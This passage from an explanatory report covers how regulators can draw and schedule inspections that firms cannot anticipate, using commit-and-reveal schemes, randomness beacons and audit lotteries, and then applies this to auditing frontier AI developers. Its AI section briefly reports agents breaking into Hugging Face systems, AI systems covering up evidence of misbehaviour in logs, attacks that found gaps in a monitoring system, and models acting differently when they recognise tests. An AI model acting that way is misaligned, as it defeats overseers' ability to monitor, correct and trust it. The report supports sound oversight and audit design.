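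The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but plants increased compliance only slightly. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues therefore suspected poor targeting. The experiment had changed both the number of inspections and the method of choosing plants, so they modelled the regulator's behaviour to separate the two effects.

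The researchers estimated that the regulator, left to itself, inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. The threefold difference comes from the model, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on how well the model describes the regulator and the plants.

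Targeting can deter as well as detect if violating makes a visit more likely. For example, a regulator might have a pollution signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and inspect a quarter of the sites that look dirty and none that look clean. A site that violates then faces a 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 chance of inspection, which is enough to deter the site in the earlier example, whose threshold is 0.2. A site that complies faces only a 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 chance. If every site complies, the regulator makes a quarter as many visits as it would need with an even draw.

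The saving disappears if firms can control the signal. A site that learned how to look clean would face no inspections and could violate freely. Discretion also lets inspectors serve their own interests, for example by sparing a plant whose owner has bribed them. J-PAL describes this as a tension between rules that standardise inspectors' behaviour and the flexibility to pursue the worst polluters. The results from Gujarat are strong evidence against replacing informed choices with a draw that gives every site the same odds, but they are not evidence for letting firms know when a visit is coming. In the example above, the regulator still draws at random among the sites that look dirty.

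### When notice makes the inspection better

Some inspections work badly without an appointment. An inspector may need to speak to the engineer who designed a system, see records kept at another office, or look inside a machine that staff must first shut down. If she arrives unannounced, she may see so little that she has to come back. US workplace safety law generally prohibits advance notice of inspections, but allows it where the workplace has to make special preparations.

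Notice can also reduce the number of inspections a regulator needs. Suppose inspectors find an existing violation on 40 percent of surprise visits, because staff and records are often unavailable, and on 80 percent of announced visits. To reach a detection threshold of 0.2, the regulator would have to inspect with probability 0.5 without notice and 0.25 with it.

Announcing the date has a further advantage where inspectors are corrupt. An inspector who knows the date of a surprise visit can sell it, so only the firms that pay are warned. When every firm gets the same notice, inspectors have no tip to sell, and the regulator knows how much time each firm had to prepare.

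All of this depends on what firms do with the warning. If they hid half of the violations that an announced visit would otherwise have found, the visit's detection rate would fall from 80 to 40 percent, and the regulator would again need an inspection probability of 0.5.

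## How to draw and schedule inspections that are hard to anticipate

Where firms can fix or hide violations quickly, a regulator still needs to surprise them. A firm can anticipate an inspection by working out how the selector draws, counting the months since the last visit, or noticing that inspectors are preparing a visit. The regulator has to deal with all three, because any one of them is enough to remove the surprise.

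### Fixing the list before the draw

The regulator should write down every site and its odds of selection before it draws random numbers. If the numbers come first, whoever edits the list controls the result. Suppose dice have already picked positions 3 and 8 on a list of ten sites. An official who wants to spare the site in position 3 can swap it with the one in position 4, and the draw will still look fair.

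An official can also repeat the draw until she likes the result. The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) points out that a machine tumbling numbered balls produces only a few results an hour, while a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes. The final selection would not reveal the repeated draws, because a single random draw could have produced it too. If she is drawing two sites out of ten and wants to spare a particular one, she has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on the first draw and a 96 percent chance of succeeding within two.

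A draw that outsiders can check also benefits honest regulators. *Unpredictable Sampling*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a port where officials test one crate of fruit, find a pest and block the whole shipment, which rots. Later tests find no other infected fruit, and the officials admit that an anonymous caller had told them which crate to open. With a verifiable draw, the exporter could have checked whether the crate was chosen at random or targeted.

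If a regulator fixes its inspection list in advance, a site that opens afterwards cannot be selected until the next list. A regulator with many new sites should therefore renew its list often.

### Public seeds

Election officials in Colorado and California use dice to make draws that anyone can check. They count a sample of ballots by hand to confirm the machines' results, and a program selects the sample from a random seed. Colorado officials generated the digits of the seed for the 2025 audit by rolling 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). *California Regulations § 20120 Random Seed* requires at least five days' notice of the meeting, where randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling the dice. Observers can reproduce the sample from the published seed,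 the program and the list of ballots, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*.

Such programs typically use a *hash function*, which turns any file or number into a long number that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to the input, or to find two inputs with the same output. The program hashes the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on, until it has enough numbers. It can then divide each one by the number of sites and use the remainder to pick a site. With 500 sites numbered 0 to 499, the number 92,657 leaves a remainder of 157 and selects site 157.

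The range of possible random numbers must be much larger than the number of sites on the list. Two ten-sided dice give 100 possible results. If a regulator used them with a list of 60 sites, sites 0 to 39 would each correspond to two results and sites 40 to 59 to only one, so the last 20 sites would be half as likely to be selected as the others. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) uses 512-bit numbers, which make this bias negligible for any realistic list.

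A *randomness beacon* is a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times, so it can replace the dice. NIST's prototype issues 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a time stamp and a digital signature. Each of these *pulses* includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST cannot change an old pulse without being detected.

Kelsey and colleagues explain how to use a beacon for an audit. The auditor writes a statement that specifies the beacon, the exact time of the pulse, the items on the list, the number to select and what happens if the beacon fails. Before the pulse, the auditor publishes a hash of the statement and the selection program. When the pulse appears, the auditor hashes it with the published hash to get the seed, then runs the program. Anyone who later receives the statement and the program can check them against the published hash and repeat the draw. If an auditor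 can't publish anything beforehand, Kelsey and colleagues recommend using the noon pulse, preferably on the first of the month, because another choice might look as if the auditor had tried many pulses and kept the most convenient one.

Users of a single beacon have to trust its operator. The documentation for drand, a rival system, says that users cannot verify that NIST's numbers are random. In drand, several independent organisations hold shares of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that no smaller group can predict or bias the value. Kelsey and colleagues show how to combine several beacons so that the result is sound as long as at least one of them is run honestly. An inspectorate that makes one draw a month may prefer dice, which are easier to explain.

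Once a seed from dice or a beacon is public, anyone with the list and the program can work out the selection. This hardly matters for ballots, because voters have already cast them and officials can keep them locked up until the check. But a restaurant could run the program, learn that it will be inspected, and clean its kitchen before the inspector arrives. Publishing the seed before the visit therefore suits audits of things the audited party can no longer change.

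### Brazil's audit lotteries

Since 2003, Brazil's Controladoria Geral da União (CGU), a federal agency, has used a public lottery to select municipalities for anti-corruption audits of how they spend federal money. Municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants are eligible. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, each has a 1.3 percent chance of selection in any one lottery, but an 8.6 to 26.4 percent chance over a mayor's term, depending on the state. By 2015, the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

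Mayors learn from the lottery that auditors are coming, but by then they have already spent much of the money being audited. The auditors compare the accounts with actual spending and check whether the municipality delivered the services it paid for. A mayor who had paid for a clinic that was never built could not build one before the auditors arrived, though he could still try to fix the paperwork.

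Researchers compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that the CGU had audited before. A lottery had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, so the comparison works much like an experiment. The municipalities with an earlier audit had 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption, but no less mismanagement, such as misfiled documents. Using a model, the researchers estimate that nearly 72 percent of the reduction comes from the legal consequences of an audit. These results show that audits can reduce corruption when the draw is public, but not how much of the reduction, if any, comes from the difficulty of predicting the draw.

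The lotteries' one avoidable weakness is that they exempt an audited municipality from the next several draws, so its mayor knows that he is safe for a while. Without this exemption, few audits would be repeats soon after an earlier one. If each municipality had an independent 1.3 percent chance of selection in every lottery, only about one audit in 77 would go to a municipality selected in the previous lottery, and about 8 percent to municipalities selected in any of the previous six.

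### Secret before the visit, checkable afterwards

The computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a way to keep a draw secret while it is in use and let the public check it afterwards. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes his example, in which the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) selects airport passengers for extra screening. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number, R, and commits to it, as if sealing it in an envelope. It then generates a second number, Q, in public, for example by rolling dice. The seed for the selection is R + Q. At the end of the day, the TSA reveals R. Varma explains in *Accountable algorithms* that R makes the selection unpredictable and Q makes it random.

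An example with single digits shows why this works. Suppose R is 7 and the dice give a Q of 5. The sum is 12, and the TSA keeps the last digit, 2. The TSA must commit to R before the roll, since otherwise it could choose an R that gave the digit it wanted. Once R is fixed, a fair roll makes every last digit equally likely, so the TSA cannot control the result. A passenger who saw the dice cannot work out the result either, because she doesn't know R.

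A published hash of R can serve as the envelope. R must then be long, because if it were a single digit, anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched. An inspectorate could combine this *commit-and-reveal* scheme with the procedure for beacons:

1. Fix the list, each site's odds, the program and the rules for exceptions, and publish a hash of them all.
2. Choose a long random number R in secret and publish its hash.
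3. At a time announced beforehand, obtain Q from public dice or a beacon.
4. Hash R, Q and the hash from step 1 together to produce the seed, and run the program in private.
5. Carry out the visits.
6. Publish R, the list and the program, so that anyone can repeat the draw and compare it with the visits that took place.

This procedure also helps a regulator commit to carrying out the audits it selects. The tax authority in the model by Graetz and colleagues could still skip an audit that costs more than it recovers, but everyone could see that it had.

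An official who dislikes the result could claim to have lost R. The regulator can guard against this by giving a sealed copy to a court in step 2, although more people could then leak it. Once Q is public, R reveals every visit in the draw to anyone who also has the list and the program. A regulator should therefore draw for short periods and use a new R each time. If it draws a month at a time, a stolen R exposes at most one month of visits.

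The regulator also cannot prove that any selection was fair until the last visit of the period. A *verifiable random function* (VRF) removes this delay. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, defines a VRF as a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The regulator would enter a site and a month, such as "site 157, March", and convert the output to a number between 0 and 1. If the site's chance of selection was 1 in 12, the regulator would inspect it when the number was below 0.083. The inspector could then give the site's manager a proof that the selection was correct, without revealing anything about other sites.

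The secret key needs more protection than R. If the inputs are just sites and months, whoever holds the key can work out every selection for years ahead. A dishonest official could also generate many keys and keep one that spared a particular site. The regulator can prevent both by adding a fresh public random number to the inputs each month, starting after it has registered its public key. But until the regulator replaced a stolen key, the thief could still work out each month's selections as soon as the new number appeared.

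Goldberg and colleagues warn that some verifiable random functions (VRFs) guarantee a single valid output per input only if the key was generated honestly, so a regulator that rigged its key might be able to prove two different results for the same site. An elliptic-curve VRF, used with a check on the public key, avoids this. Most inspectorates would probably find commit-and-reveal easier to run and explain than a VRF.

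### Keeping the risk constant

None of these methods hides an inspection date that a site can work out from the schedule. To keep each site's chance of inspection the same every month, the regulator has to return the sites it has just visited to the pool before each monthly draw (*sampling with replacement*). With a monthly chance of 1/12, a site would then have a 23 percent chance of another visit within three months of the last.

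Drawing each site separately makes the workload uneven. If a regulator gives each of 120 sites a 1/12 chance of inspection each month, it will make ten visits a month on average, but anywhere from 4 to 16 in most months. If it instead draws exactly ten of the 120 each month, every site still faces a 1/12 chance, and inspectors can plan their time. However, a company that could count visits across the whole industry would know after the tenth that there would be no more that month. The regulator can limit this problem by not publishing its findings until the month is over.

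Regulators that have to visit every site about once a year can use random repeat visits to maintain some risk of inspection after the annual visit. Nursing homes already make more effort while a revisit is possible, but a home that passes has no corrections to check, so it has little reason to expect a revisit. Gandhi and colleagues report that 83.9 percent of inspections between 2013 and 2019 found at least one deficiency with the potential for at least minimal harm, which leaves about one home in six in that position. A random draw should include those homes too. Repeat visits can be short, since they only need to cover things that a firm can change quickly. If each takes a fifth as long as a full inspection, repeating a quarter of inspections adds 5 percent to the workload.

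A regulator that selects by risk also needs to give sites that look safe a minimum probability of inspection. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an airport rule that always selects people on a search list and selects everyone else with 5 percent probability. According to the post, passengers should be able to verify that their selection was correct without learning whether they were on the list.

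Such a minimum can take many visits away from risky sites. Suppose a regulator can make 100 visits a year to 1,000 sites, of which 100 look risky. A 5 percent minimum for the other 900 uses 45 visits, which cuts each risky site's chance of a visit from 100 percent to 55 percent. A 5 percent chance also deters a site only if the penalty is at least 19 times what the site gains from the violation. Even where penalties are lower than that, the visits are useful because they test the risk scores. If 9 of the 45 found serious violations, the regulator would know that its scores were missing many of them.

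The airport rule always selects people on the list, so anyone who gets through without a search learns that she isn't on it. An inspectorate can avoid giving companies the same certainty by selecting high-risk sites with a probability somewhat below 1.

### Working within legal deadlines

Under a constant hazard, some sites go a very long time between inspections. If each site has a 1/12 chance of inspection each month, the share not visited in 24 months is (11/12)²⁴, or 12.4 percent. Many laws don't allow a gap that long. Even where it is legal, a regulator would find it hard to explain why one site in eight had gone two years without an inspection, especially after an accident at one of them.

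A hard limit on the time between visits makes a visit certain for any site that reaches the final month without one. The table compares ways to handle this limit, assuming that the regulator otherwise includes every site in a monthly random draw. The only visits a site can foresee are those made solely because the limit has been reached.

| Arrangement | Monthly risk before the limit | Visits per site per year | Visits a site can foresee exactly |
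|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.3% | 1.00 | None |
| 24-month limit, same monthly risk | 8.3% | 1.14 | 14% |
| 24-month limit, same number of visits | 6.8% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 24-month limit, higher monthly risk | 17.5% | 2.12 | 1% |
| 36-month limit, same monthly risk | 8.3% | 1.05 | 5% |
| Remote check after every 24 months without a visit | 8.3% | 1.00, plus 0.14 remote checks | None |

The certain visit at the end does little harm to deterrence, because the site will comply in that month. Funding it from a fixed budget can do more harm, because the regulator has to lower the risk in every earlier month from 8.3 to 6.8 percent. For the firm in the three-schedule example with a penalty of 12, the threshold is 7.7 percent, so this small reduction would end deterrence for the first 23 months. Keeping the original risk requires 14 percent more visits, which would be worth the money in this case.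 The regulator should record the results of the forced visits separately, since sites have had time to prepare for them.

Raising the base rate until almost nobody reaches the limit more than doubles the number of visits. The increase would be even larger for nursing homes. To leave only 1 percent of homes without a visit after 15 months, agencies would need to give each home about a 7 percent chance of inspection each week, or roughly three and a half inspections a year. Gandhi and colleagues cite reports that health departments are struggling to complete even the inspections that the current standard requires. Unpredictable timing also can't make up for many lost visits. In their simulation, unpredictable timing with a quarter fewer inspections saves about 735 lives a year, compared with 886 under the present schedule.

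A later limit requires far fewer extra visits. Moving it from 24 to 36 months cuts the share of foreseeable visits from 14 to 5 percent, with about 5 percent more visits than if there were no limit. Legislators would have to agree, and some sites would go up to three years without a visit, which is reasonable only if their condition changes slowly or the regulator has other ways to notice trouble.

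The option in the last row of the table separates the two purposes of a deadline. If a site goes 24 months without a visit, the regulator examines its records or holds a video inspection, and the site stays in the monthly draw. This takes about one remote check for every seven visits. A site can foresee the remote check and prepare its paperwork, so a good result should not reduce its chance of a physical visit. The option works only if the law accepts a remote check as an inspection. Where it does, this seems the best option, because it limits how old the regulator's information can get without making physical visits easier to predict.

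### Keeping the visit secret

Even when the draw is good, companies can learn the result from the people who carry it out. The simplest protection is to draw as late as possible. Inspectors could keep certain days free and learn where they are going that morning, so that for most of the month there is no list to leak. Drawing late makes travel and preparation harder. An inspector who learns her destination at eight o'clock cannot read a long file on the site first, and a regulator with distant sites may have to draw the region a week ahead and the site on the day.

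Fewer people should know the result, too. If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of letting it slip, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 18 percent with ten people and 6 percent with three. The people who know include the driver, the hotel and the interpreter. But when only a small group knows, nobody outside it can notice if a member warns a friend. Commit-and-reveal can prove that the draw was fair, but not that everyone kept the result secret.

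A regulator would do better to make its travel preparations routine than to use decoys. It could hold long-term visas for its inspectors, keep interpreters on retainer and book rooms in the same cities every month whether or not it needs them. Decoys work badly unless they make preparations look much the same everywhere. If a regulator books hotels near four plants and visits one, a plant that hears of a booking knows only that it has a 25 percent chance of a visit, but a plant that hears of no booking knows that it is safe.

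Working hours and familiar inspectors can also make visits predictable. An inspectorate that works from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a factory that runs at night can break the rules during the other 128. The regulator can include evenings and weekends in the draw, though this means paying overtime. It should make some of these visits even if inspectors find less, because otherwise factories face no risk of inspection during those hours. Rotating inspectors between districts makes it harder for staff to recognise them, although a new inspector knows less about each site.

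Where several businesses share a building, inspectors can enter more than one at the same time, or draw the order of their visits at random so that no business can count on a warning. They can also vary what they check. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that a smuggler finds it harder to prepare for a checkpoint whose procedures change at random from day to day. It also cites research in which such changes made guards less bored and so more vigilant.

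### Testing whether an outsider can predict the visits

A regulator can test how predictable its inspections are by asking someone to forecast them. The forecaster should have a strong incentive to succeed and access to everything a company could see, including the law, the list of sites, published findings and the dates of past visits. A former compliance manager would be a good choice. If a language model makes any of the selections, the forecaster should also have access to that model.

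Suppose the regulator inspects 40 of its 500 sites each month. It gives the forecaster its records up to the end of one month and asks which 40 sites it visited in the next. It then reveals the answer and repeats the test for the following month. Someone guessing blindly would name 3.2 of the right sites a month on average, or about 38 in a year. They would rarely get more than 50 in a year by luck, so a higher score suggests that the selections follow a pattern. The forecaster must not see later records, because a company would not have had them at the time.

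If the regulator deliberately gives some sites higher odds of inspection, the forecaster will beat random guessing just by naming those sites. The fair benchmark is therefore the expected score of someone who knows the intended odds. Only a score above that benchmark shows that the draw or schedule has revealed additional information.

The forecaster should also name safe sites and months, meaning those with no inspection, because knowing these helps a violator more than knowing the date of a visit. If the forecaster names 100 combinations of site and month as safe, and each has an 8 percent chance of a visit, about eight should have had one. The chance that one or none did is below 0.3 percent. Nursing home inspections would fail this test, since anyone with the dates of past inspections could name the sixth month after each visit as safe.

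A small inspection programme produces too few visits to test reliably whether a forecaster can predict them. With ten sites and two inspections a year, five years of records contain only ten selections, and random guessing would get two of them right on average. The regulator can instead run its selection software with thousands of invented seeds and give the forecaster the simulated records. This tests the software and the schedule, and can be done before the first real inspection. It cannot detect leaks from other sources, such as a hotel booking or an official who talks about an upcoming visit.

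To find leaks, a regulator has to look at what companies do just before a visit. Daily staffing reports made this possible for nursing homes, and other regulators could use electricity consumption or delivery records. A regulator that suspects a leak could also give different officials different false destinations and watch which sites start to prepare. This would somewhat reduce trust among its staff, and it could miss a leak if the company acts on tips only when it has serious violations to hide.

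## Inspecting AI developers without being anticipated

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, can foresee nearly every outside inspection they face. As of December 2026, the main laws, agreements and pledges on these inspections do not require random selection or unannounced visits. Some do make it harder for a developer to predict what inspectors will examine once they have access, which may matter more than keeping the date unpredictable.

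### What the law provides

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies risk fines if they don't respond or if their answers are incomplete or misleading. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model directly if that information is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

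The company always gets a warning, because the Commission's AI Office has to request access in writing and state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline. Before that, the Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. By the time the access request arrives, the company may already know from that dialogue or an earlier information request what worries the Commission.

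The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission ask an AI company for any access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires this. With those logs off, the company knows when the evaluators may start but cannot watch which tests they run. The Commission could choose those tests at random, though the regulation doesn't require this.

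Illinois has the only US law that requires independent audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety requirements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can also agree the dates with the auditor, because the law fixes only the yearly interval. The payment may not depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

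Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so it could choose some of them at random. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Standards for financial audits require some unpredictability, but the law doesn't specify whether that requirement applies to safety audits. Each report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer keeps the full report, so before each new audit it knows how the last one worked.

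New York's RAISE Act and California's frontier AI law did not require independent audits as of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so they gave developers no audit to anticipate. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 mainly concerned who may check developers. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license auditing organisations, but developers would still hire them.

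### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether its controls and monitoring operate as intended. The passages on these assessments in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* set no dates and do not mention surprise. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can settle the timing with an auditor of its choice.

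The US government also vets some models itself. Newsday reported that an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. The detailed framework was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Developers that take part know roughly when the review will happen because they choose the release date.

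Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings.

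OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

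OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but many safety researchers say the pilots fall short of it. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

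| Arrangement | Who sets the date | Who sets the subject | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation | Commission | Commission | Written request with a deadline |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer and auditor, within a yearly limit | The law | Yes, since the developer hires the auditor |
| New York and California | No required audit | No required audit | Not applicable |
| US review before release | Follows the developer's release date | Federal government | Yes |
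| White House accord | Company and its chosen auditor | Broadly, the accord | Not specified, but the company arranges the audit |
| METR at Anthropic | No single date, as the team is on site | Largely METR, outside the excluded areas | Not needed for each inquiry |
| OpenAI pilots | OpenAI and the assessor | OpenAI and the assessor | Yes, through an agreed scope |

### Why surprise is difficult

A health department can leave a restaurant unsure whether an inspector will come this month, because it has thousands of other restaurants to visit. An AI inspectorate would have perhaps half a dozen developers to inspect. If it had one team and drew one of six developers each month, the other five would know they were safe until the next draw once they learned where the team was. Several small teams with independent draws would avoid this, but the inspectorate would have to find and train more evaluators.

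Outside evaluations also tend to follow developers' own schedules. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August risk reports in the months after each appeared. A developer that picks its release date can therefore roughly predict when testers will see the model. It can prepare the version they will test, and it may have used the model internally for months before then. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate way to manage models' risks, because models can be dangerous before public release.

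Investigations after an accident are less predictable, because the developer doesn't know in advance when the accident will happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, at first with only two days on site and eventually with six. OpenAI still decided when the investigators could come in and for how long.

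An auditor paid by the developer it inspects may agree on the dates and the list of files with the developer beforehand, in the hope of winning next year's contract, even if the law forbids payment for a favourable result. Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

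Developers also learn what an auditor wants to see when they negotiate access. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, described external auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements to access and scope. An auditor who asks for the files of one training run reveals which run she plans to inspect. She reveals much less if she negotiates access to the files of every run and then privately draws one at random.

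A developer has good reason to vet visitors before giving them access to unreleased models. If clearance takes two weeks, requesting it gives the developer two weeks' notice of the visit. A regulator could avoid this by having each developer clear a pool of inspectors once a year, well before assigning them to visits. The EU's rules partly allow for this. The Commission may keep a standing list of experts and appoint from it without another selection procedure, but companies can raise concerns about an expert's independence, so they presumably learn the expert's name.

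### What an auditor can still choose at random

A developer that knows it will be audited may still not know which of its activities the auditor will examine. Suppose it does 40 substantial training runs a year, and the auditor has time to examine eight closely. If she picks eight at random, each run has a 0.2 chance of selection, which is just enough to deter a violation if the stakes are the same as in the ten-site example. If a contract limits her to the largest run, the audit won't catch a violation in any of the other 39.

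The largest run is worth examining because it may produce the most capable model. The auditor could always include it and draw seven of the other 39, which would give each of those a 0.18 chance of being selected. That is slightly too low in this example, so she would need time to examine one more run.

The developer writes the list of runs from which the auditor draws, so any run it leaves out cannot be selected. The auditor can check the list against the computing power the developer used. If the developer's data centres recorded 100 million chip-hours and the listed runs account for 93 million, the developer has to explain the other 7 million. Like any other inspector, the auditor should settle the list before drawing from it.

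Logs of what AI agents did inside the company are harder to cover because there are so many. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A random sample can be small enough for people to read. If one log in a thousand contains a violation, a random sample of 3,000 logs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. One person reading 60 logs a day would finish the sample in 50 working days.

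Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a million logs contain a single serious violation, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. An auditor therefore also needs searches aimed at particular behaviour, and leads from the company's monitoring system. But she should not sample only from the logs that the monitor has flagged, because she would miss whatever the monitor missed. In 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

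The auditor also has to know that the logs are genuine. In October, METR warned that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. A developer could send the auditor a hash of that day's logs every night. If she later picked a day at random from the past year, the company could not change that day's logs without her noticing. Like Brazil's audit lotteries, such a draw covers past conduct. The hash would not reveal changes an agent made to a log before the company computed the hash.

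Auditors can also choose which staff to interview at random. Suppose 200 people work on a project and ten know about a serious problem. If an auditor draws 20 people from the full staff list, there is about a 66 percent chance that at least one of them knows. The chance falls to zero if the auditor has to draw from a company-approved list that leaves out all ten. Random selection also gives some protection to employees who want to report a problem, because being interviewed doesn't suggest that somebody complained. That protection depends on private conversations, which METR has asked developers to allow.

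An auditor can make unannounced remote checks on models that are already on the market. She can open ordinary customer accounts, send test questions at random times and compare the answers with those of the version that evaluators approved. The developer would struggle to tell her from its other customers if she paid and wrote as they do. These checks cover only what the company sells, and its terms of use may prohibit some of the most useful tests. A model can also still recognise that it is being tested when the timing is a surprise, and Apollo Research reports that this awareness affects how models behave.

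### Sampling chips and workloads

A developer could also train a model that it never declares. To catch this, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would collect the records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run produced each record.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them worked on an undeclared run. If inspectors draw 300 chips individually, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If only 100 chips worked on the run, they would need to draw about 3,000 for the same chance.

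Inspectors would need to sample individual chips rather than whole racks, even though checking whole racks is more convenient. Chips used for the same run are often close together. If each rack holds 100 chips, the undeclared run might occupy ten racks out of 1,000. Drawing three racks at random would cover 300 chips but find the undeclared run only 3 percent of the time.

Inspections depend less on surprise if chips keep reliable records of their activity for months. If inspectors could see only what a chip was doing when they arrived, a developer with an hour's warning could stop an undeclared run and start something harmless. With saved records, the developer would have to remove or replace the chips to hide the run, which is slower and easier to notice.

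The proposal faces several technical obstacles. The chips would need to run weight-recording software that their owner cannot alter. Inspectors would also need to know where all the chips are, so Shavit's plan includes monitoring the supply chain. Storing the weights themselves could expose valuable secrets, so a practical system would store hashes and let the developer prove what the hashes match. Inspectors would still have to repeat parts of the declared training to check the developer's account, but the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

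Inspecting data centres also raises legal problems. A developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, so the inspector needs access from a firm that is not under inspection. Neighbouring machines may hold other customers' data. Contracts could authorise random checks in advance, but a regulator would probably need new powers to make cloud companies accept them.

### Legal limits on unannounced visits

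Commission officials can arrive without warning in competition cases, but not when they inspect general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline before it gets access. It could shorten the deadline in urgent cases, but a surprise visit would need a change in the law.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if a business owner refuses to let them in. They do not need evidence of a violation at that site. A court can issue the warrant without telling the owner first if the inspectors chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A documented random draw would be strong evidence of neutral criteria. The ruling concerned an agency with a statutory power to inspect, so an AI inspectorate would need a similar power before it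 could rely on the ruling.

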